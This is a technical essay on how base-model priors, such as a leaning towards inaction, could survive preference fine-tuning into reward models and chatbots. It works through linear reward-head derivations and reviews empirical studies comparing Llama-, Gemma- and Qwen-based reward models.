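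The crossed design is good at finding what distinguishes Llama from Gemma, but it could miss a prior that both learned from human writing in general. This is a serious limitation because the priors in question are likely to be shared. If a prior comes from writers' habit of omitting uneventful defaults, or from people's readiness to regret what they did, it should appear in any large collection of human text, and competing developers train on much of the same web text.

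Researchers could detect a shared prior by altering the pretraining data. They could train two copies of a base model on text that differs only in how it treats unchosen options. For example, they could add many uneventful accounts of patients finishing treatment as planned to one copy's text. They would then build a reward model from each copy with the same preference data. A reliable difference in δ between the two reward models would show that the effect of the added text survived preference fine-tuning.

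Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but judged it too expensive to be realistic. Small models would be cheaper, but a prior might survive in a small model and not in a large one, or the reverse. Researchers could also continue pretraining an existing base model on the altered text. This would show that such text can create a lasting prior, but not that ordinary pretraining had already created one.

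A reward model with no pretraining would be an even cleaner comparison, but it would have to learn language from the preference data alone.

A human benchmark is more practical. Suppose 60% of people would leave things alone when the friend is about to act, and 45% would when the friend is waiting. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these percentages correspond to gaps of about 0.41 and −0.20, which average to a δ of about 0.10. If a reward model calibrated to the same scale has a δ of 0.40, human preferences like these would not explain most of its leaning. Such comparisons are feasible, at least for chat models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder's preprint compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found more omission bias in the models.

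The human benchmark would best come from the raters who labelled the preference data, or from people like them. Their instructions matter too, because a rater may prefer a cautious reply from a chatbot and still act boldly herself. If the reward model has a stronger leaning than the human benchmark, the cause is still uncertain, since instruction tuning could have produced the difference. If the model's leaning matches people's, it may have learned it from the labels, inherited it from their writing, or both.

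### When favouring the default is reasonable

Someone might object that δ measures good sense rather than bias, because defaults are often chosen by people who know something. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) made this case in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*. They concluded from four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving that people stay with defaults partly because a policymaker's choice of default reveals the policymaker's attitude. Participants playing policymakers were more likely to make donation the default if they were willing to be donors themselves, and participants who learned of a donation default inferred that the policymakers favoured donation. A preregistered replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, also tested what people infer when there is no default. It found that people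 see having no default as closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling.

How much a default reveals depends on who set it and why. In *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence* (McKenzie, Leong and Sher, 2020), 146 students imagined arranging lunch with a friend and chose which restaurant to propose as the default. About 88% proposed the one they had been told they preferred, so the friend could have learned something about their preference from the proposal. The paper also describes an earlier game in which one player set a default for another. The first player chose the helpful default 98% of the time when the players' interests matched, but 56% of the time when they conflicted. Because 56% is close to chance, the second player had little reason to trust the default when interests conflicted.

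This creates a problem for the deer example. Its two versions are supposed to differ only in the default, but they also differ in the evidence about which outcome is better. A friend who knows how to euthanise animals and is getting ready to do it has presumably judged that it is right, while a friend who waits for instructions has revealed less of their own view. The infusion case is less affected, because the doctor has said that finishing and stopping are about equally reasonable, and the booked appointments add little evidence about which is better.

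Suppose each default is evidence for its own outcome, worth i in the reward model's scores. The two gaps become v + i + δ and −v + i + δ, and their average is δ + i. Changing how the default came about could separate i from δ, but adding more mirrored pairs of the same kind would not. If the average is 0.4 when an expert chose the default and 0.1 when a clerical error produced it, then about 0.3 of the 0.4 was a response to evidence, and the remaining 0.1 would be a better estimate of δ.

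Intervening can also be risky because it may fail or be impossible to undo, and a chatbot usually knows less about a situation than the people who arranged it. A mirrored pair is meant to exclude these considerations by stating what will happen under each choice, but a reward model trained on ordinary conversations may still favour the caution that ordinary cases deserve. Researchers could test this by specifying that the intervention is safe and easy to reverse, then checking whether δ falls. Some leaning might well remain because the added information had not affected the reward model's scores.

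None of this affects whether a prior persists, since a reward model can inherit a sensible leaning as easily as a foolish one. It does affect what a developer should do about the prior. A developer who trained away all of δ + i would also remove the reward model's ability to learn from a doctor's plan. Economists face a similar problem with pension defaults, where people may stay put because switching is a real burden or because they are making a mistake. *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows that if switching is a real burden, the best policy tends to be a default that few people will want to leave. If people are staying by mistake, it tends to be one that pushes them to choose for themselves.

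## How a prior could survive preference fine-tuning

A scalar reward model's last layer starts with random weights, so a base model's prior about inaction can affect the scores only through the layers below it. This is easiest to see in a simplified reward model whose lower layers never change.

The lower layers turn each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, φ, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to give the score, r = w·φ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this setup in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, using features from a pretrained model with its last layer removed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the linear assumption as standard in recent theory, although developers usually train the lower layers too.

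### How training moves the weights

Let d be the features of the preferred reply minus the features of the other reply. The Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is −log σ(w·d), and its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − σ(w·d)) d. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size η gives:

w_new = w + η (1 − σ(w·d)) d

The factor 1 − σ(w·d) is the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong reply winning. It is always positive, so each step moves w in the direction of d, and moves it further when the reward model was more wrong. After any number of steps, w equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of the differences in the training pairs. If the two replies in every pair have the same value for some feature, these steps never change the weight on that feature. (Some optimisers also shrink all weights slowly towards zero.)

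Training on a preference pair also changes the scores of replies outside the pair. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that one gradient step on the reward head changes the score of any other reply, with features φ′, by η(1 − σ(w·d))(φ′·d). Here η is the learning rate, σ is the logistic function, w is the head's weights, and d is the preferred reply's features minus the rejected reply's. The other reply's wording affects this change only through φ′. A pair about how to phrase a complaint could therefore raise the score of advice to let an infusion course run, if the lower layers represent that advice more like the preferred complaint than like the rejected one.

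More pairs of the same kind won't determine the weights that the existing pairs don't constrain. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows, but their measure of error ignores any direction in which the pairs never differ. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) similarly concludes that nobody can recover the true weights exactly if the features in the data do not span the whole space. More varied prompts reduce the problem.

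### The same pairs on two base models

Suppose a reward model has two features. One is high when a reply is cautious, and the other is high when it concerns a medical decision. The two replies in every training pair differ only in caution, by 0.5, so d is (0.5, 0) when the rater prefers the more cautious one. Raters prefer the more cautious reply 73% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ(0.5 × w₁) = 0.73, which means w₁ = 2. If the weights start at zero, training ends at w = (2, 0).

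None of the fine-tuning pairs concerned whether to act or leave things alone. The researcher now scores both kinds of advice with reward models built from two base models, A and B. The features below are averaged over both versions of a mirrored pair, so the outcomes cancel and the difference in score between the two kinds of advice equals δ, the preference for inaction.

| | Features of advice to leave things alone | Features of advice to intervene | Gap in score | Predicted wins for leaving things alone |
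|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 1.2 | 77 in 100 |
| Base model B | (0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0.2 | 55 in 100 |

Both reward models have the same weights, so the difference between them comes entirely from the features. Base model A represents leaving things alone as cautious, perhaps because it learned from many stories in which people regretted acting, while base model B hardly makes this connection. The reward models predict the training pairs equally well and would predict new pairs about caution equally well too, so a developer's usual accuracy checks wouldn't reveal the difference.

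A contributes an association here, and the raters' liking for caution turns it into a preference. If raters had disliked caution just as strongly, the weights would be (−2, 0) and the reward model built from A would score inaction 1.2 lower. A base model's prior could therefore survive fine-tuning and still raise or lower the scores, depending on the preference data. This complicates the crossed design, because the effect of the base model would vary with the dataset. A dataset that produced w = (1, 0) would halve the difference between A and B, and averaging its results with those from a dataset that produced (−1, 0) would hide the difference completely.

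An experiment by Razin and colleagues supports the idea that preferences spread through features. They trained small reward models on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred replies expressed agreement in only four wordings, and the rejected replies expressed disagreement in only four. The scalar reward models then ranked paraphrases of these replies perfectly. This generalisation is useful, but a reward model that has learned to prefer caution could extend that preference to inaction in the same way.

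### When the lower layers change too

Full fine-tuning can change the features. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed the simplest case, a network with two linear layers that computes features Mx from an input x and scores them with weights v. They used squared error on single examples, but the argument also applies to preference pairs. Each training step on a pair changes M by a multiple of v(x⁺ − x⁻)ᵀ, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the inputs for the preferred and rejected replies. If an input direction is orthogonal to x⁺ − x⁻ for every training pair, its features stay exactly as they were after pretraining.

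Features in other directions do change, and this unevenness is the distortion in the paper's title. The weights v adapt to the features that changed, so they can be wrong for the ones that didn't. In experiments on ten image datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on average than training only the last layer for familiar kinds of image (85% vs. 83%), but less accurate for unfamiliar kinds (59% vs. 66%). If this happens in reward models, features related to inaction could stay the same while their effect on the score changes in size or even in sign.

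Kumar and colleagues reduced the distortion by training the last layer alone before training the whole network, which made the features move 10 to 100 times less. Building a reward model this way might also preserve more of the base model's prior.

Real language models are not linear, and training on one topic can change the features of another. Razin and colleagues note that when features change, their formula gains extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. They trained every layer in their experiments, and the results still matched the predictions for fixed features, so the extra terms didn't outweigh the basic mechanism there.

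Whether the features survive may depend on how long fine-tuning continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several forms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these forms (half in the main experiment). The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, but continued to represent them as equivalent to the remaining ones for orders of magnitude more training steps. Results were similar for models trained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one language.

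Halving the learning rate would roughly double the time before the models stopped producing the missing forms, but quadruple the time before the representations decayed. Shrinking the weights during training sped up the decay, and pulling them back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it. Reward-model training often lasts only one or two passes through the data, so it might finish well before such features decay. But these models were trained to predict text, and a preference loss could behave differently.

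Reward models provide more direct evidence. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied six reward models from the Llama 3.1 8B family using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal states into many simpler features and rebuild the states from them. Autoencoders trained on the base model rebuilt the reward models' states well in layers 0 to 9, but the error rose by orders of magnitude in higher layers. Sun and colleagues attribute this rise to reward-model training.

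This suggests that the upper layers change a good deal. It doesn't show how much of the change comes from preference data, since some of the six models started from an instruction-tuned model, and reconstruction errors can grow with depth even in a base model. The features that Sun and colleagues linked to text formatting were mostly in layers 1 to 3, where the match with the base model was good. But a prior about inaction depends on what a passage means, so it probably relies more on the higher layers, where the match was poor.

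The information may remain even when the match is poor. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how language models read out what they represent. From the middle layers upward, it found this effect at positions after a text but not within it. Scalar reward models usually take their score from the end of the reply, so a reward model could keep a base model's representation of the advice and still use it differently.

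### Low-rank updates

Many developers avoid changing every weight. With LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, they freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction to it:

W = W₀ + s·CD

Here C and D are narrow matrices, s is a fixed scale, and the rank is the number of columns in C. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, LoRA at rank 32 trains 192,000 numbers instead of 9 million. C starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained weights.

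LoRA may preserve more of a prior than full fine-tuning does, and studies of forgetting give this some support. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested whether fine-tuned models kept their earlier general abilities. After training on programming instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 and a LoRA model 0.509. After training on mathematics, the scores were much closer, at 0.559 and 0.567. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also reports evidence that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts a model's word probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, with the changes concentrated in places such as the beginnings of sentences.

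But LoRA doesn't guarantee a small change. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) broke weight matrices down into directions ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest pretrained directions, whereas LoRA often added strong new ones unlike any in the pretrained matrix. Weakening these "intruder dimensions" restored much of the models' ability to predict ordinary text, with little loss on the new task. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but with some choices of scale and learning rate it caused more.

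None of these studies tested reward models, and a model could keep its general abilities while losing a particular prior. Still, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA at rank 32, so the base-model differences that survived in their experiments might have been smaller under full fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with both methods would test this and take fairly little compute.

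### Pairs that do concern inaction

Suppose the developer now adds pairs that compare leaving things alone with intervening, and raters are evenly split. An ideal reward model would score the two equally and would still predict that cautious replies win 73% of the time.

With only two features, the reward model built from A cannot do this. Advice to leave things alone and advice to intervene differ only in caution, so the new pairs and the old ones push the same weight in opposite directions. If there are equally many of each, training settles at about w₁ = 0.77. The preference for inaction falls from 1.2 to 0.46 but doesn't disappear, and the predicted win rate for cautious replies falls from 73% to about 60%, so both predictions are now wrong.

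Suppose A now has a third feature that is 1 when a reply advises leaving things alone and 0 when it advises intervening. Both replies in each caution pair have the same value for this feature, so without the new pairs its weight stays at zero and the gap is still 1.2. With the new pairs, training can reach w = (2, 0, −1.2), which reduces the gap to 2 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 1 = 0 without changing the predictions about caution.

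Real language models have thousands of features, so the second case is probably closer to practice. In that case, the mix of pairs no longer changes the final weights, but it affects how quickly training reaches them. If only one pair in 10,000 concerns inaction, a single pass through the data may leave the third weight near zero. A prior can therefore survive even though the data contain the evidence needed to remove it.

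The example also shows a limit of pessimism, the remedy Zhu and colleagues recommend for gaps in preference data. Pessimism means marking down options that the data represent poorly when training a model on the scores. This could help with the third feature, because the caution pairs provide no evidence about its weight. With two features it would not help at all, because leaving things alone and intervening would differ only along the caution direction. The data cover that direction thoroughly, even though no rater ever compared the two options.

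Training on relevant preference pairs can change what a reward model favours. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model, one of which had also been trained on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a language model to label features of each text and estimated how much each feature added to the score. With the extra training, the estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This shows that preference data can reverse a leaning, but because the earlier version was already a reward model, it does not show that such data can remove a leaning inherited from a base model.

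The later version still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. This may partly reflect faulty labels rather than a prior that survived fine-tuning. The language model that labelled the features agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both versions did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did.

If the features separate inaction from caution, a developer might not need new training. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last layer's weights to reduce a reward model's bias towards attributes such as length and sycophancy. A similar edit could set the third weight to −1.2, if the developer knew about the leaning.

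### Models that keep the word-predicting layer

Some preference training adds no new layer and instead uses an implicit reward model, which scores a reply y to a prompt x as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β is a fixed scale. Before training, the two models are identical, so their ratio is 1 and every reply scores zero. The initial scores therefore don't depend on how much probability the starting model assigns to inaction.

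Training can still bring back some of the prior, though perhaps erratically, because the updates depend on the model's features and on its word probabilities. In the agreement experiment by Razin and colleagues, implicit reward models ranked the original replies perfectly but got only about 2% of the paraphrases right. Raising the probability of one wording had lowered the probability of others with the same meaning. An implicit reward model might therefore favour "let the treatment run" and disfavour "don't cancel".

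A word-predicting layer has far more weights than a scalar layer. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) explains that a scalar layer has one weight per feature, while a word-predicting layer has one per feature for every token in the vocabulary. With 4,000 features and 100,000 tokens, the scalar layer has 4,000 weights and the word-predicting layer has 400 million.

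When an LLM judge answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a reply is good, its score isn't divided by a frozen copy's probabilities. The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" equal (u_yes − u_no)·φ, where u_yes and u_no are the last layer's weights for those two words. The difference u_yes − u_no takes the place of w, but its initial values come from pretraining.

Suppose this difference starts at (0.5, 0, 0.5) in a judge built from A, and the developer trains the judge's log-odds on the caution pairs. The first weight rises to 2, and the third stays at 0.5 because the pairs never vary that feature. The judge then favours inaction by 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7, compared with 1.2 for the scalar reward model, so a prior survives in the last layer as well as in the features. This calculation covers only the simplest judges, because a judge that writes out its reasoning first uses the last layer again for every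 word.

### How a prior can enter a chatbot twice

When developers train a chatbot on reward scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the model it started as. Christian and colleagues write the objective as the average reward minus (1/β) times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. Despite the name, π_base is usually an instruction-tuned model. The best solution is:

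π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt, so the odds of one over the other are the starting odds multiplied by exp(β × the gap in their scores).

Suppose the starting model's odds of advising inaction over intervention are 1.5. The reward model scores the outcomes equally but adds a δ of 0.4 for inaction, and β is 5. The new odds are 1.5 × e², or about 11. The table separates the contributions of the starting model and the reward model.

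| Starting odds for inaction | δ in the reward model | Odds after training | Probability of advising inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 11.1 | 92% |

If both leanings come from pretraining, the prior has entered twice, once through the chatbot's starting probabilities and once through the scores. Christian and colleagues point out that work on the KL penalty addresses only half of this problem. Weakening the penalty lets the chatbot move further from its starting model, but it also raises β, which magnifies any leaning in the reward model. At β = 10, a δ of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 55. Doubling every reward score would have the same effect as doubling β. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty, in which case a higher β means a smaller effect.)

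A strong preference between the outcomes would limit the damage from δ. In the deer example, that preference outweighed δ when the friend was waiting for instructions, so advice to leave things alone scored 0.6 lower than advice to intervene. With starting odds of 1.5 and β = 5, the chatbot would advise inaction about 7% of the time, compared with 1% if δ were zero. δ has much more influence on close decisions such as the infusion patient's.

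The formula describes the best possible solution, and actual training may stop well short of it. The chatbot and the reward model may also come from different base models, whose priors can differ. If the chatbot initially favoured intervening by 3 to 2, the same reward model would still lead it to advise inaction about 83% of the time.

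## Evidence that reward models differ by base model

Reward models built from different base models score some replies differently even after identical training on the same preference pairs, at least when the replies are single words for things people value. Such differences are expected if base models' priors survive preference fine-tuning. The best evidence for them comes from two papers by overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford.

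Christian and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. One developer had trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom".

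This contrast looks larger in the rankings than in the scores. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, "freedom" would win only about 53 of 100 comparisons with "LOVE".

Christian and colleagues (2026) also measured how closely each pair of reward models agreed in ranking the tokens, and whether pairs with the same base model agreed more. On its own, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in token ranks. But reward models with the same base model may also have the same developer or size, or a similar place on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. When the researchers analyzed all four factors together, leaderboard place explained nearly everything and the base model's contribution fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.10). A stepwise analysis kept both leaderboard place and base model, with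 coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05.

So 27% is probably too high for the separate effect of the base model, but the small coefficient may be too low. A better base model can raise a reward model's place on the leaderboard, so controlling for place may remove part of the base model's effect. Base model and leaderboard place are also hard to separate in this sample, because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th.

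### Ten reward models and two word lists

The 2026 paper tested the same ten reward models on 54 prompts and grouped the answers by meaning. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording. The answers came from two dictionaries that psychologists had already validated. The Big Two dictionary lists words for agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers ranked 263 words from the first and 2,040 from the second by reward score, then took the median rank of each category for each reward model and prompt.

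When the prompt was for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. When the prompt was for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that gave every agency word a bonus, perhaps because those words are common, would have scored them higher for both prompts.

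The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a good deal.

The difference is also relative. Of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the two families' shared vocabulary, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also had more words for relationships than for individual goals. Christian and colleagues emphasise these top answers, which matter most for a chatbot trained on the scores.

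The results for moral categories were less consistent. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, as Gemma-based models did with loyalty and sanctity words. These differences look more like a tendency to score certain words highly than like a value. A test for priors about inaction would also need to ask opposite questions, since a reward model might score "wait" highly whatever the question was.

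Comparing published reward models cannot isolate the effect of the base model. These ten came from five developers, who didn't all use the same preference data or methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could explain some of the difference between families.

### The same split before preference training

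If reward models inherit the split, it should already be present in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers to the 54 prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and base versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing.

Both results are highly significant (p < 0.001). Each observation in the test is a prompt, and each set of 27 prompts combines three adjectives, three endings such as "ever" or "in the world", and three ways of asking for a single word. The significance therefore shows that the split doesn't depend on the exact wording. The test compared only two base models, so it can't show that other pairs would differ in the same way.

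The researchers then looked for the words on which the two families differ most. Run backwards, the previous section's formula for the best chatbot gives the reward that would turn one language model into another. For turning Gemma into Llama, the implicit reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = log π_Llama(y|x) − log π_Gemma(y|x),

up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. In this form the measure is nearly useless, because it gives enormous scores to junk. Suppose Gemma gives some stray piece of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million. Its score is about 9.2, although neither model would ever produce it. An answer that Gemma gives 10% of the time and Llama 60% of the time scores only 1.8.

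Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the difference by the average of the two probabilities. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

MWLR = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The real answer now scores about 0.63 and the junk about 0.00000005.

To check that the measure finds real differences, the researchers created a known one by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that always named one of ten words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", as the best thing. They trained it until it answered every held-out prompt with one of those words. They then counted how many of the ten words each of eight measures ranked among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Four measures found all ten when the test prompts had the same chat formatting as the training prompts. Without that formatting, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with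 a version that weights by the second model's probability alone. The researchers chose the mixture because swapping the two models only flips the sign of its scores. The test was easy because the fine-tuning made an extreme change, so a measure that passes it could still miss a subtle one.

For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the measure ranked "Freedom" first of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. On this one prompt, "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap nearly always grew with model size. The measure itself may cause some of that growth, because a language model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer produces larger weights and log-ratios than one that spreads it over several.

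Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differ in the same direction as Llama and Gemma themselves. Raters' shared preferences explain this less easily than they would explain agreement between a reward model and its base model, so these results are better evidence of inheritance than such agreement would be.

### Identical training from different starting models

Christian and colleagues ruled out most of the remaining alternative explanations with controlled experiments. They trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and two passes through the data. The data was either the Skywork dataset, with about 77,000 pairs, or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection, Unified Feedback. In an exploratory extension, they added a third starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

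| Preference data | Pairs | Reward models compared | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 13,000 to 53,000 | Llama and Gemma | Remains |
| Skywork | 77,000 | Llama and Gemma | Smaller than at first, but remains |
| Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Llama and Gemma | Largely mitigated |
| Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Qwen and either of the others | Remains |
| Other developers' mixture, then Skywork | Over 630,000 | Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | Large |

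In the Skywork runs, the researchers saved each reward model every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few and then levelled off. Training moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision" and "accuracy". By step 4,000 of 9,578, about 88% of token pairs in the Llama-based model and about 93% in the Gemma-based one were already in their final order.

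Each step used 16 pairs, so the first pass through the data ended at around step 4,800. For most of the flat stretch, the reward models were training on the same pairs for a second time, so the flat stretch does not rule out that more data would help. The runs on Unified Feedback are better evidence of the effect of new pairs, and in those runs the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew. Christian and colleagues conclude that roughly 100,000 pairs or more are needed to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The choice between the two datasets had little effect.

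The threshold of 100,000 pairs for Llama and Gemma does not hold for other base models. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened. Training on 106,000 pairs did not close its gap with either Llama or Gemma. Without repeated runs on different seeds, it's also unclear how exact the threshold is for Llama and Gemma.

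The last row of the table has the most pairs and is the hardest to interpret. Christian and colleagues did not train its reward models but used published ones. Their developers kept the word-predicting layer and added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text from its hidden states. This may well have protected the base model's priors too. The large gap could mean that 630,000 pairs are not enough, or that the regulariser stopped the pairs from having their usual effect. Christian and colleagues say that separating these explanations would take more targeted experiments. The obvious one is to train on the same pairs with and without the regulariser.

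The same confound affects some of the earlier evidence, because three of the ten published reward models come from this developer, including the pair that favoured "love" and "freedom". The confound doesn't affect the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, which used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so those models are the main evidence for inheritance.

### Chatbots that weigh honesty against kindness

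A separate group found a similar pattern in chatbots. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. Someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five might call it "not amazing", which is kinder than the truth but still informative. The psychological model gives each possible remark u a utility:

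U(u) = ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)

The three terms reward the speaker for conveying their real opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. The speaker chooses a remark by the same rule the shopper uses in the salad example. The researchers could estimate the weights ω by recording which of eight remarks a language model chose for cakes, poems and presentations of varying quality.

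The researchers did this throughout preference training for eight chatbots, combining two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods. The biggest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The datasets had the expected effects. For instance, chatbots trained on pairs that emphasise harmlessness ended up with a higher weight on the listener's feelings. But the Qwen-based chatbots kept a higher weight on information than the Llama-based ones, regardless of dataset or training method.

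The chatbots did converge on one measure, φ, which the model of polite speech also estimates. It is the balance between information and kindness that a speaker wants to project, where 1 means all information. With DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama lower. With PPO, which trains on a reward model's scores, all four chatbots ended at about 0.7. This may be because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is itself built on Llama 3. If so, a leaning in one reward model could spread to chatbots built from quite different base models.

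This study supports the idea that starting models have a lasting effect, but it measures chatbots' choices, not reward scores. Murthy and colleagues first used ordinary fine-tuning to train every chatbot on the preferred replies, which they think may have reduced the differences between starting models.

### Reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed

An older experiment isolates pretraining more cleanly, though its models are small by current standards. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The five copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and which sample of the same web text each copy saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds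 and no instruction tuning in between, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

On new pairs like their training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the top score to different outputs more than half the time at every size. Reward models from the same pretraining run differed less often. The differences grew when the researchers trained a language model to maximise one reward model's scores, because the language model's outputs became less like the preference data.

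Pretraining therefore affected the scores in ways that the preference pairs did not remove and an ordinary accuracy check would miss, as with the invented base models A and B in the previous section. But all five copies learned from the same kind of text, so these effects were largely accidental. Llama and Gemma may also differ partly by chance, and not only because of what their developers trained them on.

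Christian and colleagues reply that the effects of a random seed should vary from one model to the next, whereas the split between agency and communion appears across minor releases and sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This makes chance a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Still, models in one family share a developer and probably much of their training text and methods, so 21 pairings of Llama with Gemma are much closer to one comparison between families than to 21 independent ones.

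Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether combining reward models cancels out these differences. They averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose among candidate summaries. With the largest models, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting model 90% of the time when the five reward models had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they shared a seed, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

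Averaging failed when all five reward models made the same mistake. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After the chatbot was trained on the averaged scores, about half of its replies did. The researchers don't trace this habit to pretraining, but a prior shared by every base model would also survive averaging. Later work on ensembles that need less compute is of little help here because, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it varied only the fine-tuning.

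### Opinions and identity groups

Other studies have found social biases in reward models without showing where those biases come from. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' scores on controversial topics with the opinions of different demographic groups. The reward models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, and prompting them to reflect a particular group's views did not fully solve either problem.

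Christian and colleagues (2025) report that some words for minority groups were among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever in both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based model from the same developer. They also compared the ten reward models' rankings with those from a website where people choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The site's users ranked "Black people" around 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the item's average rank across the reward models was about 6,600th. These users aren't a representative sample, but the difference is very large.

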